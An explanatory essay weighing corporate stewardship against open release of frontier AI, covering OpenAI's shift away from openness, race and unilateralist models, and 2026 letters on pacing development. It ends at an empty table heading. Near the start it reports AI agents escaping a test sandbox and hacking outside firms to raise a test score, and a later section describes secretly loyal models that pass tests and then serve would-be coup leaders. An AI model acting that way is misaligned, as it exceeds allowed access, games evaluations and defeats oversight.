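# Corporate stewardship of frontier AI and open diffusion: who should control the most capable systems

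## What corporate stewardship and open diffusion propose

Corporate stewardship and open diffusion are rival ways of governing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Under corporate stewardship, a few companies bound to a public mission build these systems, control them tightly and ration their use on the public's behalf. Under open diffusion, capable AI spreads widely, so many parties can run, study and change it, and no small group has exclusive control. Both camps promise that everyone will benefit, but they disagree about whether people should receive the benefits through a company or have the technology itself.

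Getting hold of the technology means getting a model's weights. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that the model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but copying its weights is no harder than copying any large file. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further. They can also undo or leave out the developer's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring used to stop the model from helping with dangerous tasks.

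### The range of release options

A developer has options between keeping a model secret and offering it as a free download. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman treats release as a scale with many points, five of which matter most here.

| Option | Who can use the model | Who has the weights | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in-house | The developer's staff and internal systems | The developer | Yes |
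| Restricted access | Users whom the developer has vetted | The developer, sometimes also chosen partners | Mostly |
| General access through a paid service | Anyone who accepts the terms | The developer | Yes |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone who downloads them | No |
| Fully open source | Anyone with suitable hardware, who can also study how the developer built it | Anyone who downloads them | No |

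Keeping a model in-house limits who may use it but does not guarantee that the model stays contained. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

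With a paid service, the model stays on the company's computers. Customers use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Because all the traffic passes through the company, it can filter requests, cut off a user or change the model overnight. It can also raise prices, hide flaws from the public or withdraw the service, which is why Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* disputes that closed services are inherently safer.

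Open-source AI requires more than open weights, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. In addition to the weights, the Open Source Initiative's definition requires the complete code for training and running the model, detailed information about the training data and methods, and the legal freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Most open-weight releases fall short of this, as Truthout explains. Their users can run and adapt the model but don't get a full account of how its developer made it.

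Developers can also move a model along the scale in steps, which gives them time to watch for trouble before the next step. But nobody can reverse the release of open weights, and sometimes the developer does not choose when it happens. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 as a hosted model, planning to release the weights afterwards. Solaiman recounts that someone leaked them 12 days later.

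Corporate stewardship and open diffusion differ in their default. A steward decides for each model how widely to release it, whereas supporters of open diffusion start from wide release and expect anyone who wants an exception to justify it. The two approaches can overlap, because a steward can publish the weights of a weaker model, and many companies that favour open weights also sell closed services.

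### How OpenAI moved from openness to stewardship

OpenAI tried several of these options in its first five years, and its founders' emails show why it changed course. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. In June he proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where the right use was not obvious, Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology founders, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, would decide. Yet Altman described the purpose as individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". The email, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, combines the two models by putting a committee of five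 in charge of distributing the technology widely.

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself to the public in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no need to earn a return for investors. Its public message was mainly about distribution. It said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", and that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and share any patents with the world.

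Three weeks later a correspondent sent Musk a blog post arguing that open AI research was dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the argument for his co-founders. If AI improves very suddenly (a "hard takeoff") and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange to defend itself against his lawsuit.

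The argument depends on both suppositions, and the email contains no defense of either. It also gives a practical reason for sharing everything in the meantime, which is that openness helped with recruitment. OpenAI did not hide the idea completely. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted a reply to a fact-checker at *Wired* saying that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later, for instance with a potentially dangerous technology. He also argued for diffusion in that reply, on the grounds that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check.

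The founders also worried about stewards. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms gave him a path to absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to create a structure that could let one of them become the dictator. A few months later Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, objected to openness on commercial grounds. He argued that a laboratory that publishes its work but cannot compete on computing power might be helping Google for free, since Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale.

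By April 2018 OpenAI had put much of this thinking into a public document, the Charter. It declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity and promised to avoid uses of AI that harm people or "unduly concentrate power". It argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how AGI turned out. It expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It also made the unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

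This is already corporate stewardship in most respects, because the company has a public mission, works at the frontier and decides what to release. The Charter names no outside body that could hold the company to its terms.

### GPT-2 and the move to paid access

OpenAI first made major use of that discretion in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company published a much smaller version and a technical paper but withheld the full model. It feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It quoted the Charter's line about publishing less. It acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model. Withholding it would at best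 limit how many did so at first and give the field some time to discuss what such models might do.

The company then released the model in four sizes over nine months. In May it published a version with 345 million weights and shared the two largest with partners in AI and security research. It based the decision on factors including how easily each size produced coherent text, how soon others were likely to replicate it, and what misuse had come to light. OpenAI released the next size in August and warned that malicious use or a partner's findings could still change the plan. It released the full model in November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but adding that it could not be aware of every threat.

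The episode is less conclusive than people on either side tend to suggest. The model may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have helped. It is impossible to tell which from the record, because OpenAI released GPT-2 only in stages. Altman has since called the worry misplaced in hindsight, though he credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them.

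With GPT-3, a much more capable model, OpenAI instead kept the weights to itself and in June 2020 began selling access through an API. One reason it gave was that a commercial product would help pay for its research. (OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, according to a timeline from OpenAI (2024).) It also cited control, since it could not predict what customers would do with the model. In a passage that VentureBeat quoted, it called an API "inherently safer" than an open-source release because it could adjust access later, which it could not do once people had downloaded the model.

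Both reasons favoured the same decision, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced it. Open releases raise the same difficulty. In an October 2022 email, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to do it before a rival did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email came out in Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026) reprinted it.

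### The Charter and "Our principles"

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles*, a new statement under its chief executive's name. Altman (2026) describes two possible futures, one in which a few companies control superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and one in which people hold that power in a decentralised way. He considers the second much better.

Taken alone, that sentence rejects corporate stewardship. The rest of the document is much closer to it. Altman wants everyone to have access to AI, and he wants democratic processes, not only AI laboratories, to make the key decisions. But he does not name a process or body that would make them. Nor does he propose publishing the weights of OpenAI's best models, which remain closed; the only weights he mentions are GPT-2's. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he does not offer competing providers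 as an alternative either. If decentralisation means that end users have AGI at their disposal, OpenAI can stay a central provider and still call itself a decentralising force.

Altman wants to spread the use of AI, while supporters of open weights also want people to have the models themselves, because a company that runs a service can change its terms or switch it off. News Anyway made a similar point in August 2026, when Altman presented the moment as a choice between "AI authoritarianism or liberty" while his company kept its models proprietary.

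The new text also commits OpenAI to less than the Charter does. It drops the promise to stop competing, as Desmarais points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. The new text has no counterpart to the Charter's fiduciary duty to humanity. Under a new principle of adaptability, OpenAI might trade some of its users' empowerment for more resilience against AI's risks, and it promises to be open about when, how and why its principles change.

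The old promise was weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival shared its values and worked out the details case by case. Still, outsiders could have compared the company's actions with that promise. A promise to explain changes to its principles leaves the company free to make them.

### Two letters in July 2026

In the summer of 2026 the dispute produced two open letters within four days. The first, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on 24 July, shortly after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had come close to the performance of the best American systems. Its signatories are companies and organisations, and they urge US policymakers to:

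- widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers;
- invest in shared datasets, tools and tests;
- avoid premature restrictions on open models;
- keep ordinary distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, legally distinct from the unlawful extraction of value from closed models.

The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', that a broad community finds and fixes more flaws, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

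Individual employees of AI companies signed the second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. They warn that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Competition discourages each company and each country from slowing down alone. The employees therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of frontier AI development. The blogger thezvi, who reprints and endorses the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the employees want to prepare the means of slowing down and are not calling for a slowdown now.

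*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has a copy of the list saved on the first day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. All but 18 worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). An estimate that thezvi reproduces, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts the signatories at only 9.8% of the workforce at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its laboratory DeepMind. But the signatories include senior staff, among them the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

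The table shows where some of the main developers stood by early August. The employee numbers come from the first-day list.

| Developer | Open Weights and American AI Leadership | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Company endorsed it; 330 employees signed |
| Google | Signed | 191 employees signed |
| Meta | Signed | 62 employees signed |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Company endorsed it; 533 employees signed |
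| SpaceX, including xAI | Signed | No prominent signatory |
| Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi K3) and DeepSeek, both Chinese | Did not sign | Not among the main employers |

The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted at the launch that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the first 25 signatories, and that as leaders in closed models they had the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI signed by that evening and Google the next day. Anthropic did not sign, but replied in a statement by Amodei that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the second letter.

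OpenAI backs both letters, and can do so consistently because one concerns who may have model weights and the other how fast the most advanced systems should improve. Truthout criticizes the letters for fitting together too well, with AI spreading through the whole economy while a few companies keep the strongest systems and the infrastructure and help write the rules. The letters still conflict somewhat. Tools for pacing frontier development would presumably work best on developers that a government can find and inspect, whereas open weights put advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government.

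"Pacing the Frontier" also departs from the Charter. In 2018, OpenAI proposed that one responsible company would step aside in a dangerous race. Eight years later, employees of several AI companies wrote that none of these companies could be expected to slow down alone, and asked governments to help.

### What accountability requires

Both camps say they want to prevent unchecked power, and a widely used definition of accountability helps explain what a check consists of. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must answer. The actor must give the forum *information* about its conduct, there must be *debate* in which the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor must face possible *consequences*.

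A restaurant owner and a food inspector have this relationship. The owner must open the kitchen and show the temperature records. The inspector can ask why the fridge was warm all weekend, and she doesn't have to accept the first excuse. If the answers are bad enough, she can fine the owner or close the restaurant. She would hardly know what to ask without the records, and she could only give advice if she had no power to impose these penalties.

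Bovens's test is demanding for both approaches. Altman writes in "Our principles" that OpenAI deserves an enormous amount of scrutiny, and he promises to disclose changes to its principles. That provides some information and perhaps some debate, but no consequence if OpenAI answers poorly. Open weights provide more information than a closed service because anyone can examine the model. But once copies have spread, developers, vendors and the institutions using them can blame one another, as Truthout observes, and it may be unclear who, if anyone, has to answer.

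### The decisions a steward has to make

A company that wants to act as a steward, or a government that wants to rely on one, has to settle several questions, roughly in the order below, because the later ones hardly arise until the earlier ones are settled.

1. Are a few developers really safer than many?
2. What binds a company to its public mission when money or rivals pull the other way?
3. Can the company keep an exclusive model exclusive, in the face of theft, distillation and competitors who catch up?
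4. When, if ever, should it publish a model's weights?
5. Who may use a model that is too dangerous for general access, and who chooses them?
6. How do the gains reach people who are neither customers nor shareholders?
7. Which outsiders can inspect the company, question it and make it change course?
8. What should the company do when a government orders it to hand over, alter or withhold a model?

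Supporters of open diffusion don't need to answer some of these questions, such as how to keep a model exclusive. They still have to explain how they would prevent serious misuse of weights that nobody can recall after release, and who is responsible for the harm when prevention fails.

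## Deciding whether a few developers are safer than many

Corporate stewardship rests on the assumption that frontier AI is safer with three or four developers than with thirty. One worry behind it is that developers who race each other may cut corners on safety, and another is that one careless release may do harm that other developers' caution cannot undo. The opposing worry is that a company with no equals has nobody to stop it. Researchers have worked out these arguments in some detail, and in September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies made statements that bear on all of them.

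### How racing erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry about racing as a simple game in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is random, with every value between 0 and a ceiling µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

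The ceiling µ expresses how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. At µ = 2, the most capable team possible is ahead of the least capable by twice what any team could gain from dropping all its precautions. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

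Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. The risk of disaster also rises by ε if that team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

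A team therefore risks less by being reckless as the number of teams grows, while it gains just as much. A team in a crowded field expects to lose, so it rarely expects to face the results of its own carelessness. Enmity matters just as much as the number of teams. When there is no enmity (e = 0), these uninformed teams all choose total safety, regardless of how many there are. This is the best support the model offers for a public mission, since a company that truly didn't mind who succeeded would have no reason to cut corners. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a responsible rival close to AGI would have reduced both enmity and the number of teams.

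The result depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks to catch up. If everyone knows everything, the gap Δ between the two strongest teams determines the outcome. The runner-up could overtake the leader by cutting its safety to Δ below the leader's. To deter this, the leader lowers its own safety to Δ/e, where the runner-up would gain no more from winning so recklessly than from losing, so the leader keeps very little safety when its lead is narrow.

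With full enmity and µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity cuts the 60% to 20%. But having more teams is occasionally safer. With e = 0.5, µ = 5 and teams that know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. In that setting only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a five-way race is unlikely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still think merging teams would usually help and splitting them would help only in very specific situations.

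Nobody knows the values of µ and e for the real AI industry, so the percentages only illustrate the mechanism. Today's companies publish test scores and sell their models, which puts them closest to the bottom row, although they can hide what they have not released. This complicates accountability, because the information an overseer needs could intensify the race if competitors also see it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest keeping capabilities secret where enmity is high, but they admit that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

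The model also leaves out much of what divides stewardship from diffusion. Its only bad outcome is an accident caused by the winner, so a would-be dictator winning the race with a well-controlled AI counts as a success. The model has no regulators, no customers who avoid unsafe products, and no chance for a team to learn from a rival's mistake.

### When one careless release is enough

Adding developers can raise the risk of a reckless release even if they aren't racing and none becomes less careful. Suppose each of n developers has an independent 5% chance of making a reckless release over some period. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% for three developers, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

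Well-meaning developers face a version of the same problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes it for any group in which each member can take a step that affects everyone. Even if all the members want only the common good, the group will take the step more often than it should when each acts on personal judgement, because the one who acts tends to be the one who most underestimates the harm. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the equivalent in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Open weights make the problem worse because nobody can recall them. If nineteen developers hold back a dangerous model and a twentieth publishes an equivalent one, the nineteen have only delayed the danger.

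The 64% figure wrongly assumes that the twenty developers' risks are independent. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and often rely on similar tests, so if those tests all miss the same danger, they will tend to make the same mistake. If their risks were perfectly correlated, the chance of at least one reckless release would stay at 5% for any number of developers, but whenever one made such a release, all of them would. Competition could instead raise the risk. If a twenty-way race doubled each developer's chance of a reckless release to 10%, the chance of at least one would be 88%, again assuming independence.

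The calculation also assumes that all developers are equally careful. Three companies at 1% each and a fourth at 50% give a combined risk of about 51%, nearly all of it from the fourth. In that case, who the developers are matters far more than how many there are. A small group also offers little protection if its members release often. At 5% per release, three companies that each put out four models a year have a 46% chance of at least one reckless release within the year.

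Developers who know about the curse can try to allow for it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people are wrong to think the curse affects agents however they reason. Before releasing a model, a developer could ask why capable rivals have held back and treat their restraint as evidence against release. But to keep the total risk at 14% with twenty developers, each would have to cut its own chance from 5% to about 0.8%. A few companies whose leaders know each other might manage that, but a group that includes strangers and adversaries is much less likely to.

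Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents would consider the rest of the group's views before acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that they concede history does not clearly support the rule. Whistleblowers also act unilaterally, and an industry with few developers may depend heavily on them.

### Rivals as a check on power

The same arithmetic can favor having more companies when the danger is a company's own leadership. Suppose each company has an independent 5% chance of falling under leaders who would use its AI to seize power. With three companies, the chance that at least one does is again 14%, but the chance that all three do is only 1 in 8,000. Fewer companies would still be safer if one such company could succeed whatever the others did. But if the others could expose or resist it, having a single company would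 be the worst arrangement, because there would be no other company to do so.

Supporters of open diffusion generally expect concentrated power to be a greater problem than misuse. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun as saying that proprietary systems that control what people read and see pose a much greater short-term danger than any imagined catastrophe from misuse of open ones.

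In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom takes both dangers seriously. He separates the control problem (getting AI to do what its designers intend) from the political problem (getting whoever controls it to serve the common good). By openness he mainly means promptly publishing code, algorithms and research. Publishing model weights, which was not his particular focus, spreads capability even more directly.

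He thinks openness has serious drawbacks for the control problem. When everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors, so more of them stay close to the front. Suppose making an AI safe takes another six months after the system is otherwise finished. A developer with a long lead can do that work, but a developer in a close race may lose the lead to someone less careful by doing it. The same applies if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In the race model, openness raises the number of teams and narrows the differences in their capability, and both changes usually increase the risk.

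Openness looks better for the political problem because it makes a monopoly by one developer less likely, but Bostrom sees two complications. If algorithms are free, power shifts to those with the most computing power, mostly governments and businesses that are already powerful. And if the final step to very advanced AI turns out to be a single clever idea, open research could help a tiny group take that step, since they would need to add only that idea to everyone else's published work.

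Bostrom also doubts Greg Brockman's argument that many roughly equal AI agents would keep a bad actor in check. The agents might share a flaw, especially if they share code. Even if they did balance each other, they might not serve people. He observes that competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them.

He reaches no overall verdict on openness about code and science, but he favours partial openness that lets outsiders help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

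### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most direct comparison of one developer with several. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, calls it a rough research note. The note covers what would change if Western countries merged their AGI efforts into one.

A merger would end the race among Western companies, but this may bring less benefit than the race model suggests. Teams inside the merged project might still compete. Regulation could slow the companies down without a merger, and rivals sometimes push each other to be safer, for instance by scrutinising each other's systems or publishing safety research to look responsible.

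The effect of a single American project on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time for caution later. But China might respond with a merger of its own, and a project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would be hard to pause. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project would probably be harder to steal from but more tempting to attack.

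Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any company has now, and no competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would face little commercial pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the US government, because the government has only one President and limited attention to divide among developers.

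A careful design could soften this. For example, many companies might have the right to adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and the law could forbid the project to lobby or invest in media companies. Yet Forethought points out that the people in charge could abandon such rules, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive. Its very tentative best guess is that a single project is "probably net bad". That view could be wrong if, for example, only a single project could be secured against theft, or if regulation failed to slow a race among several. Forethought also thinks that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than which one is chosen.

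This argument supports having several developers rather than one, but gives little support for giving everyone the weights. Forethought's ideas for restraining a runaway leader fall between having several developers and releasing the weights to everyone. The leader might have to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power.

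### How a company's leaders could seize power

Anyone who wants to take over a country normally needs soldiers and officials to follow orders, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by doing their work. They worry about the leaders of AI companies as well as heads of state.

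In a company, the danger could come from the ordinary practice of using new models in-house before release. Suppose a company's best model can do most AI research. The company runs many copies to build a better model, which helps build the next one, and its internal systems get further ahead of anything available outside. A chief executive, or a few staff with the right permissions, could then use a large share of the company's computers to run copies without safeguards, and ask them for help with hacking, weapons design, propaganda and political strategy. Customers and rivals would have nothing comparable to defend themselves with, and might not know the model existed.

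The leaders could also train a secret loyalty into a model, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves them when it matters. If the government and armed forces later adopted the model or its successors, they would adopt the loyalty too. Forethought thinks a single developer could do this more easily, because fewer independent experts could catch it.

No one is known to have attempted such a coup, so its likelihood is a matter of judgement. The concern holds even if executives are not unusually wicked, because it takes only one person with enough access and ambition in a company where colleagues cannot see or stop what that person is doing. That makes the company's internal controls important, along with the trusts and boards that are supposed to bind it to its mission.

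In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic ranked the actors he feared might misuse AI to seize or abuse power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his remark that including AI companies was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one. He included them because they have the data centres, the models and the greatest expertise, and could manipulate the huge numbers of people who use their products every day. He ranked them below governments because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

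In another interview, reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in AI companies, "almost by accident". His ranking treats governments and companies separately. A government that worked closely with a single developer would have both the best AI and the legitimacy that companies lack, which is why Forethought worries about the two integrating.

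### The "safer hands" argument

Amodei nevertheless runs such a company because he believes that if careful people don't build advanced AI, worse people will. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic tried to find a middle way by showing that a careful company could succeed commercially, so that others would compete with it on safety. It applies similar reasoning to countries, expecting the political system where the most advanced AI emerges to shape the rules for its use and wanting elected governments to have that responsibility.

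In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many actors can build powerful AI, the risk depends on how carefully each of them trains, tests and restrains its models. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

The argument for a careful company building frontier AI holds only if someone else could build similar systems at about the same time. The company must also be more careful than its rivals, and the benefit of its care must outweigh the harm from any extra competition it causes. Finally, it must be able to stay careful when doing so requires large sacrifices.

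A new developer also adds competition. In the race model with full enmity, µ = 2 and no information, a third team raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%, even though it is no more reckless than the first two. The number of real developers has grown in a similar way. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk started xAI. Anyone who trusts themselves more than the existing developers can make the argument for starting another. It appeals most to people with a high opinion of their own judgement, some of whom will be wrong if the unilateralist's curse applies.

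### The September 2026 statements on pace

The question of whether a careful company can remain cautious came up publicly on 12 September 2026. Three days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned over fears that the company was acting irresponsibly, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The researcher, Jacob Coxon, had previously worked at OpenAI. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) quotes him as accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives".

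Amodei's September essay called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, all backed the essay's general direction within nine hours. Amodei had opposed similar proposals in 2023. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he explained that models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks.

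Anthropic committed that day to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same. To achieve the slowdown, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his warning that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

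The leading AI companies had some freedom to act without an agreement. Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* points out that they could in theory slow down at any time, though competition, the hope of profit and pushback from President Trump stood in the way. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to go ahead without the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was an election-season ploy or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

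Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei published his essay. It also had a public mission and a chief executive who believed that more time would make AI much safer. If even that company needs its rivals and several governments to act before it can slow down much, careful developers can't count on a lead to give them time, which weakens the safer hands argument. The weaker claim in Amodei's November essay, that careful developers can make each model safer than a careless rival would, still holds.

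Amodei argued that if democracies slowed down by more than the US lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. This closely resembles the race model in which all developers know each other's capabilities, where the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. Amodei also thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Democracies can take that time by themselves only if their lead is at least that long, which the strength of China's Kimi K3 makes doubtful. Alberto, in the newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers China too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead.

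Advocates of concentration can point out that four executives publicly backed the same general plan in a single day. Thousands of organisations developing frontier models could not coordinate like that, and an agreement among companies would not bind people who had already downloaded a model's weights. But the ability to coordinate also makes a few companies dangerous. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and Berkowitz was waiting to see whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

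According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might prevent some misuse, but it would also widen the gap between what companies have and what everyone else knows about. Davidson and his co-authors identify that kind of exclusive access as a condition for a coup.

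Amodei's November essay put more emphasis on legislation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) lists the five principles in Amodei's essay, which include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI builds its own successors without people. He complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

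### Which premises the disagreement turns on

The dispute depends heavily on whether one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If a single careless developer could enable an attack that nobody could contain, each additional developer would add to the danger. Additional developers would also add protection if they and their customers could help contain such an attack. The answer may differ by type of threat, for example between biological weapons and software attacks, and it depends partly on whether a model helps attackers more than defenders.

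People also disagree about whether catastrophe is more likely to come from concentrated power or from AI that its developers fail to control. Forethought puts the chance of a loss-of-control disaster at under 10%, which is lower than many other researchers' estimates, and acknowledges that a higher figure could change its conclusion. Someone who puts it at 30% could accept everything Forethought writes about concentrated power and still prefer a single project.

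A single company may not be able to choose how many developers there are. If it stays out of the race or keeps its own model secret, the others remain. Only governments, or an agreement among the companies, could hold the number down. The case for few developers is therefore largely a case for public policy, and a company can't use it to justify its own position without explaining why its participation helps.

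Whether a few developers are safer than many also depends on what companies do with a lead. It would be good evidence for stewardship if a leading company delayed an important training run or release for safety reasons while a rival went ahead. If companies instead shorten their tests whenever a competitor launches something, having fewer of them has not ended the competitive pressure to rush.

Finally, the two sides disagree about whether anyone other than a competitor can check a powerful company. Competitors have the skill to spot wrongdoing and a commercial reason to look for it, but they can't normally observe each other's internal work. Outside inspectors could see more if they had access to unreleased models and to records of who used them and for what. If they could also stop any misuse they found, the public would rely less on rival companies for protection. Without that power, a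 steward's good behaviour would depend mainly on its own staff, some of whom would have to be willing to refuse an order.

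## Binding a company to a public mission

A company that asks the public to trust it with frontier AI has to show that it will keep to its mission even when doing so costs a lot of money. Its founders may be sincere, but they can change their minds, retire or lose control to investors. Company law and charity law offer several ways to make a promise harder to abandon, though how well each works depends on who can enforce it.

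| Device | How it binds the company | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
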